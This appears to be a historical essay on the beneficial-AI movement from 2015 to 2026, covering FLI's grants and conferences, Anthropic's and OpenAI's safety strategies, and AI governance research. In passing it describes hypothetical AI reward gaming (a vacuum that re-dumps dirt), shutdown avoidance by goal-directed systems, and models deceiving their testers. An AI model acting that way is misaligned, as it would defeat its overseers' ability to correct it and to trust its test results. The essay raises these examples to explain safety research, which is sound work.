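# From research grants to regulation and pause campaigns: the beneficial-AI movement since 2017

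## What the beneficial-AI movement was by 2017

The beneficial-AI movement is a loose network of researchers, funders and organisations who believe that people must deliberately secure a good outcome from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It has no membership or head office, but one non-profit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), organised many of its early events. The movement became prominent in 2015, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, wrote in the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) that he was delighted to have helped it "go mainstream" that year.

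In the early years people in the movement mainly funded research and wrote principles. By 2026 many of them were also drafting laws, running advertisements and asking for a pause or a ban. Did the emphasis really move, and if so, why? Did people lose confidence in research, or only come to think it would not be enough by itself? A change of emphasis would not mean that policy work had replaced research. FLI, for example, published an open letter on European AI regulation in 2020 and then opened a $25 million research grant programme in 2021, according to FLI's *Our history*.

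Technical safety research is scientific work on making AI systems do what people intend and on checking that they do. Its core is alignment research. AI governance is the study and making of the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Advocacy means trying to change policy or opinion through letters, campaigns, lobbying, advertising or elections, and policy research need not involve it. Several of the movement's funders and institutes also hold to longtermism, the philosophical view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

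Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, though bills and statements define the word differently. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The later demands on developers differ in strength. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. A pause is a temporary halt to work above some level, with a time limit or stated conditions for restarting. A prohibition has no end date, and governments would lift it only if stated conditions were met.

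### Puerto Rico, January 2015

TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles* names five founders of FLI: Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, later a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. They held a launch event at MIT in May 2014. The institute relied almost entirely on volunteers in its first years.

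Its first large project was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with 79 participants. Tallinn paid for it. The organisers kept the press out, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, so people building AI were part of the movement from its first meeting.

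The programme had long sessions on the economy, on when human-level AI might arrive, and on whether an "intelligence explosion" (machines rapidly improving themselves) was science or fiction. The last morning covered law and ethics, with the legal discussion mostly about liability. Speakers and panellists, including Google's general counsel, discussed how legislators should change the law to protect both the AI industry and consumers, and who should pay when an autonomous system does harm.

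Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would come before 2060, while some experts still put it centuries away. The argument for acting was that safety research might take decades, so it was prudent to start at once. By the majority's guess, research begun in 2015 had up to forty-five years to mature. Anyone who later came to expect human-level AI much sooner had a reason to want something besides research, even if their opinion of the research had not changed.

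An open letter followed within days. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it for FLI on 11 January, and more than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning, as well as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mild. The signatories recommended "expanded research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and the letter's strongest word for danger is "pitfalls". It contains no request to slow, license or restrict anything, and nothing about human extinction. A researcher with no particular fear of AI could sign it, which helps explain why so many people did, and the signatures are therefore limited evidence that the signatories feared AI.

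### The research agenda

A longer companion to the letter, also titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), gave examples of the work the signatories had in mind. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Their short-term list opens with economics and law, ahead of any computer science. They wanted forecasts of which jobs automation would take and when, and work on liability for self-driving cars, on privacy and on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. The computer science comes under four headings:

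- verification, or proving that a system has certain formal properties;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not still behave badly;
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, or keeping people able to correct a system once it is running.

Verifying a system means proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. This does not establish validity, because a system with a flawless proof can still be harmful if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong thing to require. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This fully satisfies ψ, but the designer should have asked for a clean floor. No one can prove that ψ is the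 right requirement, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

The long-term list uses the same headings for far more capable systems. Verification becomes harder when a system can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot be used in the obvious way to confirm the accuracy of another much like it. Validity becomes the problem of aligning a system's values with human ones, since nobody can write out all human preferences as a formula. One proposal was to have the system infer preferences by watching people choose. Under control, the worry is that a system working towards almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then finish the task. A system without that tendency is called corrigible, and Russell and colleagues thought research on building one looked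 tractable.

They justified this work by comparing it to home insurance. The chance of human-level AI only has to be more than negligible to warrant a modest investment in safety, just as householders insure against fires that will probably never happen. This is a good argument for a modest research budget, but a much weaker one for a pause, which would delay the technology's benefits. People who later asked for a pause had to argue for higher odds, less time or worse consequences.

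The paper says little about policy. It asks which policies are worth studying and suggests criteria for judging them, such as whether anyone could verify compliance and whether a rule would stifle desirable technology. It recommends no policy. On autonomous weapons, it leaves open whether a ban could be enforced and whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough to write one.

### The first grants

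FLI announced on 15 January 2015 that Musk would give $10 million for research. He cited the agreement among leading AI researchers as his reason, according to the announcement reposted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme on safe and beneficial* (2015).

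FLI's *AI grant results* (2015) reported that March that about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million. The first round had $6 million of Musk's gift to spend. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 because it judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped it read the applications.

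On 1 July FLI named 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. The grants went to 32 research projects, one research centre and four conferences or teaching programmes. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives the total as about $7 million, its annual report as $7.1 million, and a later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, as $6.5 million. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million.

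Most of the projects were technical. Russell received $342,727 to study how machines might learn human values, and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, received $250,000 for work on aligning superintelligence. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University planned to develop methods for systems to recognize situations outside their experience and respond cautiously. Other grants went to Peter Asaro of the New School to study the regulation of autonomous agents, Heather Roff of the University of Denver to study human control of weapons, and Michael Webb of Stanford to study the economic transition.

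The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a centre on AI strategy and policy. That award, those three projects and two grants for meetings, one on responsible innovation and one on the future of work, add up to about $2.1 million, close to a third of the listed total. This is an upper estimate of the policy share because the centre's grant also covered technical research, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015).

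In 2015, Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, said the main risk of its grant was that the findings might not be useful. Its staff also noticed that deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, was somewhat under-represented among the winners, perhaps because small budgets had led some strong teams to withdraw. They also saw a risk that attention to AI risk might bring on "counterproductive regulation", though they expected work of this kind to make that less likely on balance.

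The movement had also begun advocacy. In the summer of 2015, FLI worked with Russell, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh and others on an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and more than 21,000 people had signed it by the end of the year. FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) listed both the grants and the weapons letter as top developments. Still, 89% of the $2.9 million FLI spent in 2015 went to research grants and only 3% to outreach.

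### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, and this time the organisers wanted an agreed text. They surveyed the participants beforehand and turned the answers into a list of possible principles, and the participants discussed a revised version at the meeting. The discussions were often contentious, according to Gizmodo Australia, but they ended with a list of 23 principles. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, a principle was included only if 90% of the scientists agreed with it.

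The 23 Asilomar AI Principles fall into three groups. The five on research issues begin with the goal of building "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence" and include funding for research on beneficial use. The thirteen on ethics and values cover safety, privacy, responsibility and human control, among other matters. The last five concern longer-term issues. One would put AI systems that improve or copy themselves under strict safety and control measures, and another would allow superintelligence to be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. The California legislature later reprinted all 23 principles in a resolution, available on LegiScan.

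Several of the 23 principles are about policy. AI researchers and policy-makers should have a healthy exchange (principle 3), teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards (principle 5), and states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons (principle 18). Nine in ten participants had accepted these principles by 2017, and later campaigners took up the same concerns. But accepting them committed nobody to very much, as tends to happen when principles need 90% agreement. They have no means of enforcement and include no demand for a pause or a particular law.

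More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of the month, according to *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The institutes at the meeting included CSER and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both from Cambridge, and the Future of Humanity Institute from Oxford. Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and FLI. The institutes shared people and donors, but each set its own programme, and no one could order the rest to change course. When FLI later took up campaigning, the movement's laboratories and other institutes could continue their research as before. Much of the surviving account of these years was written by FLI and naturally centres on it.

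### Dates, 2015 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference, open letter on research and Musk's $10 million gift |
| July 2015 | FLI names the 37 winners of its first grant round |
| January 2017 | Participants at Asilomar agree on 23 principles |
| August 2018 | California's legislature endorses the Asilomar principles |
| January 2019 | FLI returns to Puerto Rico for a meeting on beneficial AGI |
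| June 2020 | FLI publishes an open letter to the European Commission on AI regulation |
| 2021 | FLI opens a $25 million grant programme on existential risks |
| March 2022 | Tegmark testifies in the European Parliament on general-purpose AI |
| March 2023 | FLI publishes an open letter for a pause on training runs larger than GPT-4 |
| 2025 | FLI publishes the Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a prohibition |
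| 2026 | FLI publishes the Pro-Human AI Declaration |

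## The case for putting technical research first

FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), which invited proposals for a second round of grants, quoted the Asilomar principle on research funding. The case for making technical research the movement's main work rests on four claims: no law can require a safety method that nobody has invented; rules written early may lock in the wrong approach; public alarm may politicise a small scientific field; and people learn what the real problems are by working on frontier models.

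### Laws, methods and public alarm

A legislature can order developers to align their systems with human intentions, but developers can't comply unless they know how. When OpenAI announced a new research team in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), it said nobody yet knew how to do this for superintelligence. Developers relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF works only while people can judge the answers, and they could not reliably judge those of a system much smarter than themselves.

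The claim assumes that a safety law has to prescribe a method. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a law that would let developers choose how to make a model safe. As with aircraft, independent testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. But the testers would need a way to tell safe models from unsafe ones, and finding one is a research problem too. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a model that passes even very hard tests might be well aligned or might be deceiving its testers. The company thought it nearly impossible to tell which without interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing. A ban on building a system would not require such a test, but governments would need one to decide when to lift the ban.

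People who moved to policy reply that developers might not use a safety method even when it exists. A company in a race may skip a safety step that takes time, especially if its rivals skip it. Developers had their own reasons to adopt RLHF because it also made models more valuable commercially. They have much less reason to adopt a method that delays a product or makes it less capable, and a law could help there. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the feasibility of government restraints as one of the hard questions, especially between countries.

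Amodei has argued against early rules from his own experience. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or might itself act dangerously, but less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers. He had seen the same problem in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which commits the company to tie further scaling or release to safeguards. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, the ones that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort (an illustrative figure, not a measured one), while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A statute is also much harder to change than a company policy.

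This argument works only if legislators can wait until a danger is clear and still act in time. Amodei cited the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This is as much a reason to legislate early as to wait. As a compromise, he supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, so that legislators could write stricter rules later with better evidence. By June 2026 he thought it was time for stricter rules, and he worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. As head of Anthropic, he had an interest in light regulation, but the binding tests he now wants would apply to his own company too.

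There is less evidence for the claim about public alarm. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei complained that AI "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in exaggerated language that reminded him of religion or science fiction. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought people had since shifted to talking about opportunity and were ignoring many of the threats. A small field could lose money and influence in such a shift even if its results were good. But it is hard to know whether alarm caused the shift, since companies with AI products to sell would have talked about opportunity anyway. Alarm can also help. In June Amodei called public concern "democratic accountability working as it should", and he thought the backlash against unregulated AI had helped make policymakers unusually open to action.

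### FLI's 2018 grants

FLI limited its second round of grants to research on safe and beneficial AGI. It explained that many groups had entered AI safety since the first round in 2015, but that many worked on short-term issues and the problems AGI would bring still had few resources. FLI wanted to pay for projects that government science agencies and companies would not. It expected to spend roughly 70% of the money on computer science and closely related fields, and 30% on economics, law, policy, education and similar work.

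According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million. FLI gave ten of them a total of $2 million, all from Musk's original gift. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winners. About one applicant in eighteen succeeded, compared with one in eight in 2015. If even a modest share of the rejected proposals were good, FLI could have funded more good research with more money.

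| Lead researcher | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | Governance of advanced AI, including how to verify agreements | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | Mathematical theory of controlling a superintelligent agent | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Robots that learn the differing preferences of the people around them | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Overseeing systems as they become more capable | $225,000 |
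| The Anh Han, Teesside | Incentives to keep safety agreements during an AI race | $224,747 |
| Jose Hernandez-Orallo, Cambridge | What makes a system general, and which risks follow | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone, Texas | Teaching machines morality through feedback from human teammates | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum, MIT | How people cooperate without planning together first | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Inferring goals from behaviour when several agents interact | $100,000 |
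| James Miller, Smith College | A guide to utility functions, economists' models of preferences, for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

Dafoe's and Han's projects were about governance, and they received a quarter of the money. Han's team planned to model a race between developers with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread among competing players. They wanted to know which rewards and penalties would make developers keep to a safety agreement. According to the project's abstract in FLI's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, developers in a race may underestimate or ignore safety procedures. This risk is the main objection to relying on technical research, and FLI was funding work on it almost five years before it asked for a pause.

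Evans's project shows how hard it was to study advanced AI before it existed. His team wanted to examine a proposal called iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person helped by an AI system acts as a slow but more capable overseer. Developers train a new version of the system under that overseer, give the person that version as a helper, and repeat. The overseer should remain more capable than the system in training. The team could not test this directly with the AI of 2018, so they planned to have people play the part of the AI and test whether those people could solve large problems by splitting them into small, mostly independent tasks.

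According to its *Our work* page, FLI has also offered technical safety fellowships to doctoral and postdoctoral researchers since 2021, although most projects listed there are now policy, outreach or campaigns.

### Learning from frontier models

By 2023 researchers no longer needed people to stand in for capable AI, but the most capable models belonged to a few companies. Anthropic's founders thought that safety researchers had to work on such models and therefore needed an organisation that could build them and would prioritise safety.

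In *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, the company gave four reasons for working on large models. Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that is likely to come only from work on them. Ordinary customer access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers have to retrain models and examine their internal workings.

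Anthropic's staff also distrusted theory alone. AI researchers had long thought training might leave neural networks stuck in local minima (settings that no small change improves) and so prevent them from learning, but the networks learned anyway. They also turned out to have other weaknesses that theorists had not predicted.

This strategy is justified only if the safety research does more good than the extra competition does harm. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off and generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It used the first version of its model Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research before releasing any version to the public. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

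The strategy also assumes that the company will act on bad news. Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but substantial research can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to provide the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could prevent such AI from being developed. In a nearly pessimistic case, Anthropic might support halting AI progress while researchers worked on safety. Putting research first was therefore compatible with a pause if the research gave enough reason for one.

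The researcher Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive. In his notes on it, titled *Anthropic*, he wrote that the company's founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to speed up. He wrote that Anthropic had not explained why they would resist, or why other laboratories would pay attention to the safety work it published.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, or by mid-2027, as Leike explained in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI believed that superintelligence could arrive that decade, and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over the four years.

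OpenAI's plan was to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. Other AI systems would help the team judge answers that were too difficult for people to check. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the system's internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI would consider the problem solved only if the evidence convinced the wider community of machine learning and safety researchers. It did not expect research to be enough on its own, and wrote that managing the risks would also require new institutions for governance.

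The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 members to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

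When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, said he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. Fortune (2024) reported that more researchers had left by August, including another co-founder, John Schulman. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike had described the shortage of computing power publicly under his own name. OpenAI's exit agreements gave former staff a reason to keep quiet, because the company could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never enforced the clause and would change the agreements.

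OpenAI said that its other research teams would continue the team's work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety staff, and the companies argued that safety work should take place throughout a business. Critics thought a separate team was more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted to focus more on testing models under development and less on theory about future ones. Later that month, Altman announced that he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, 2024).

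A commentator in Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, which goes further than the evidence supports. The team had less than a quarter of its planned time and much less than its promised computing power, so its failure to finish is weak evidence about whether the research could have succeeded. It is better evidence that a developer can deny its own safety research the resources it promised when no outsider can enforce the promise. The objection about racing developers therefore applies even before there is a method to use. Leike had complained that the research got too little support, which doesn't suggest he had lost faith in it.

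### What Anthropic says now

Anthropic still defends building frontier models. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the strategy "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. Campaigners for a pause dispute the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. They hope to stop it, and every additional company at the frontier makes that harder.

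Amodei no longer thinks that safety research can keep up with AI development at its current speed. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that developers also had to slow the improvement of their models. He wanted the slowdown partly to allow more time for alignment, interpretability and testing, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

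Amodei returned to the subject in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He also defended Anthropic's "race to the top", its attempt to get other companies to copy its good practices. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This partly answers Matuschak's question about why other laboratories would take notice, though it rests on Amodei's own account and may not work for expensive practices that recruits never see.

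In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was also racing towards superintelligence, which encouraged others to do the same. He thought that setting a good example did not justify this if even Anthropic's best safety practices were still inadequate, and he pointed out that a company can set a good example from second place.

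## The case for studying governance before campaigning, 2018 to 2020

A safety method doesn't help if developers are free to ignore it, so someone has to decide what they are allowed to do. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then moving from Yale to Oxford, won one of the Future of Life Institute's 2018 grants to study who should make such decisions and how. According to the project summary in FLI's *Governance of AI Programme*, avoiding the worst risks would require institutions that did not yet exist, and there had been "very little academic work" on designing them.

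The case for studying governance before campaigning is that a campaign has to demand something. In 2018 nobody could say with much confidence what a good AI law or treaty would contain, and officials under public pressure might have adopted whatever proposal was already available. Research and training are also slow, which was a reason to start early. Dafoe gave a talk while still at Yale that is summarised in *Governing the AI Revolution*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford. According to the summary, he wanted to draw on all of social science and policy expertise, and he thought the world needed solutions by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline".

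### Dafoe's research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) listed the new field's questions over 53 pages. Dafoe wrote that leaders of governments and companies were already asking for guidance while scholars paid the subject almost no attention. He asked readers to imagine that, in a year's time, a leading laboratory decides a big push could achieve superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. The laboratory does not know which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. Dafoe asked what it should do and what anyone should tell governments. He thought a newcomer could need several months to learn the subject, so advisers should be trained before such a laboratory asked for help.

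He cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave machines about a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task within ten years and a 25% chance within twenty. He warned that these forecasts were not especially reliable. If they were roughly right, the field probably had at least two decades to develop, with a small chance of much less.

Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian government much harder to overthrow, it could set off a war between great powers, or its developers could fail to align it with human values. Even without these, competition could force everyone to give up what they valued in order to keep up. Only the failure of alignment is mainly a technical problem, and Dafoe thought it much more likely if companies or countries were racing. He wrote that people could greatly reduce all four risks with the right institutions, but that perhaps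 "nothing short of a technical miracle" would be enough without them. This almost reverses the case for putting technical research first, though institutions good enough to prevent misalignment would have to get the alignment research done.

He divided the field into three parts and compared each to part of planning a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the conflicts among developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan.

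One question about the technical landscape is how much safety costs and when developers have to pay for it. On the most optimistic view Dafoe described, preventing a catastrophe would take 1% to 10% of the cost of developing a system. A middling view put it at 10% to 100%, and the most pessimistic at more than the whole development cost. The world may not need radical new institutions if safety is cheap, but governments may need more extreme measures if it is expensive and a small lead over rivals is very valuable. Some people thought the problem would be manageable with two years of work on a finished system and almost impossible without them, which is close to the later argument for a pause. People who disagree about how strict a law should be may therefore disagree about a technical fact that nobody yet knows.

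In AI politics, Dafoe asked whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He found this plausible, because a developer with a rival close behind has more reason to skip precautions. But he also cited an economic model in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. If close races are more dangerous, a campaign that slowed only the leading company could increase the danger.

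He also asked when countries would agree to restrain AI. Agreement is easier when everyone knows what compliance means and can check it quickly, when nobody suffers much if another party cheats, and when cheating brings little gain. Dafoe thought AI did poorly on all of these counts. It might do better than other technologies if governments came to see an unrestricted race as a threat to everyone's existence, and he wanted researchers to start designing agreements at once. He described four possible international bodies, each stronger than the one before:

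- an agency that sets safety standards;
- a body that also checks compliance and authorises countries to punish violations, like the World Trade Organization;
- a body that can enforce the agreement itself;
- an authority that takes control of the dangerous technology, as some people once proposed for nuclear materials.

He thought the standards agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.

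Public opinion was another part of AI politics. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was unimportant. It failed, and the United States reoriented its technology policy within months. Dafoe wanted to know what might provoke a similar reaction to AI and whether that reaction would lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation". Sputnik is good evidence that public alarm can change government policy, though in this case it pushed the United States into a race.

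The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe founded that year, then surveyed the American public. Kumar (2019) noted in *FLI January, 2019 Newsletter* that relatively little was known about public opinion on AI until the centre published its results that January. In slides from the same month, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) reported that concern was more typical of women and of people with less education, less money and no experience of computer science. Most people who attended AI safety conferences were not from these groups.

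The hardest question Dafoe posed is about ideal governance. He asked what the least intrusive arrangement is that could keep new technology from causing a disaster. He thought such an arrangement might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. But a dictator could capture a body with such powers, or a majority could use it to oppress everyone else. Dafoe said ideal governance was the least developed part of his agenda and of the field.

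By 2019 this work had produced one modest idea, a "windfall clause" under which companies would promise to share profits above a very high threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. The promise should cost companies almost nothing while such profits are a remote possibility, so the time to ask for it is before any company expects to earn that much. In his 2019 slides Dafoe also added a fourth part to the agenda, on turning long-term goals into near-term policy.

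### The Centre for the Governance of AI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says it began in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, succeeding smaller groups at Yale and Oxford. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* (2017) lists a total of $299,320 for Dafoe's work, including the salaries of two research assistants. After he moved to Oxford, Open Philanthropy recommended another £323,646 (about $430,000). With FLI's $276,000, the three early awards came to a modest total of about $1 million.

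Like Dafoe's group, the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, had money to study AI governance. It received $1,536,222 in May 2017 for a fellowship, research and meetings, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* (2017).

GovAI was openly longtermist. When it left Oxford in 2021, it said it had already considered setting up a non-profit to support "the longtermist AI governance community". Dafoe had addressed his agenda to people who cared most about extreme risks, including many in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. GovAI left Oxford because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior post, the university would not let him hold both jobs, and the centre's status there depended on his position. It relaunched as an independent non-profit in October 2021, with Dafoe as a co-leader, and Ben Garfinkel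 now runs it. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to create the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). This was roughly eight times FLI's first round of research grants. One of the movement's largest early funding commitments therefore went to policy advice, four years before FLI called for a pause.

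Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Matheny said in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than supply. CSET planned to follow technological developments abroad, brief policymakers on practical options, and train staff and students for important policy jobs.

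Open Philanthropy thought that people in national security often focused too much on having better technology than their rivals, which does not prevent accidents and can start an arms race. Well-informed officials might see this in time. But Open Philanthropy also worried that regulation "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might prompt it by drawing attention to AI. It relied on CSET to communicate carefully. It also admitted that the grant might be premature, because people understood so little about advanced AI that useful advice might not yet be possible.

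CSET presented itself as nonpartisan, and Georgetown's announcement focused on security and ethics and did not mention longtermism. CSET was linked to the movement through its funder, Open Philanthropy, which believed that Matheny broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. In November 2019 CSET also received $2 million from the Hewlett Foundation for a programme on AI and cybersecurity, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019). Open Philanthropy recommended a further $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, which brought its total for CSET to about $102 million.

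### Where the people went

The institutes, their funders and the AI developers drew on the same small group of people. At Open Philanthropy, Helen Toner advised policymakers and grant-makers and investigated the grant to the Los Angeles law school. She then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's centre before joining CSET as director of strategy. Miles Brundage had just left the Future of Humanity Institute for OpenAI's policy team, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019). The same list includes Amanda Askell, a philosopher working on policy at OpenAI, and Jared Brown, who advised members of Congress at the Congressional Research Service and also worked with FLI.

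GovAI says its former staff and fellows have taken jobs in government, at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at CSET and the research organisation RAND. Its founder joined an AI company, but GovAI does not give overall numbers, so it is hard to tell whether more of its former staff and fellows went to regulate AI or to work for the companies that build it.

### Beneficial AGI 2019

Many of these people met in Puerto Rico in January 2019 for FLI's third AI conference. This time the organisers wanted to look further ahead, to AGI.

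The meeting opened with a two-day workshop on 3 and 4 January, and the main conference ran until 7 January. Only half of the workshop's first day was about technical safety, although Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, calls the workshop technical. The second day was about strategy and ended with panels on the institutions, standards, laws and agreements that people should create.

Krueger (2019) summarised the technical work for the conference. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind spoke about how to stop a machine from causing unwanted side effects. Penalising the machine for any difference from what would have happened if it had done nothing can backfire. A robot that has rescued your notebook from the rain might then pour water on it, since the notebook would have been wet without the robot. A better rule, relative reachability, penalises the machine for making states of the world harder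 to reach than they would have been from a baseline. With the right baseline, this rule gives the robot no reason to ruin the notebook, but the penalty may be impractical to compute.

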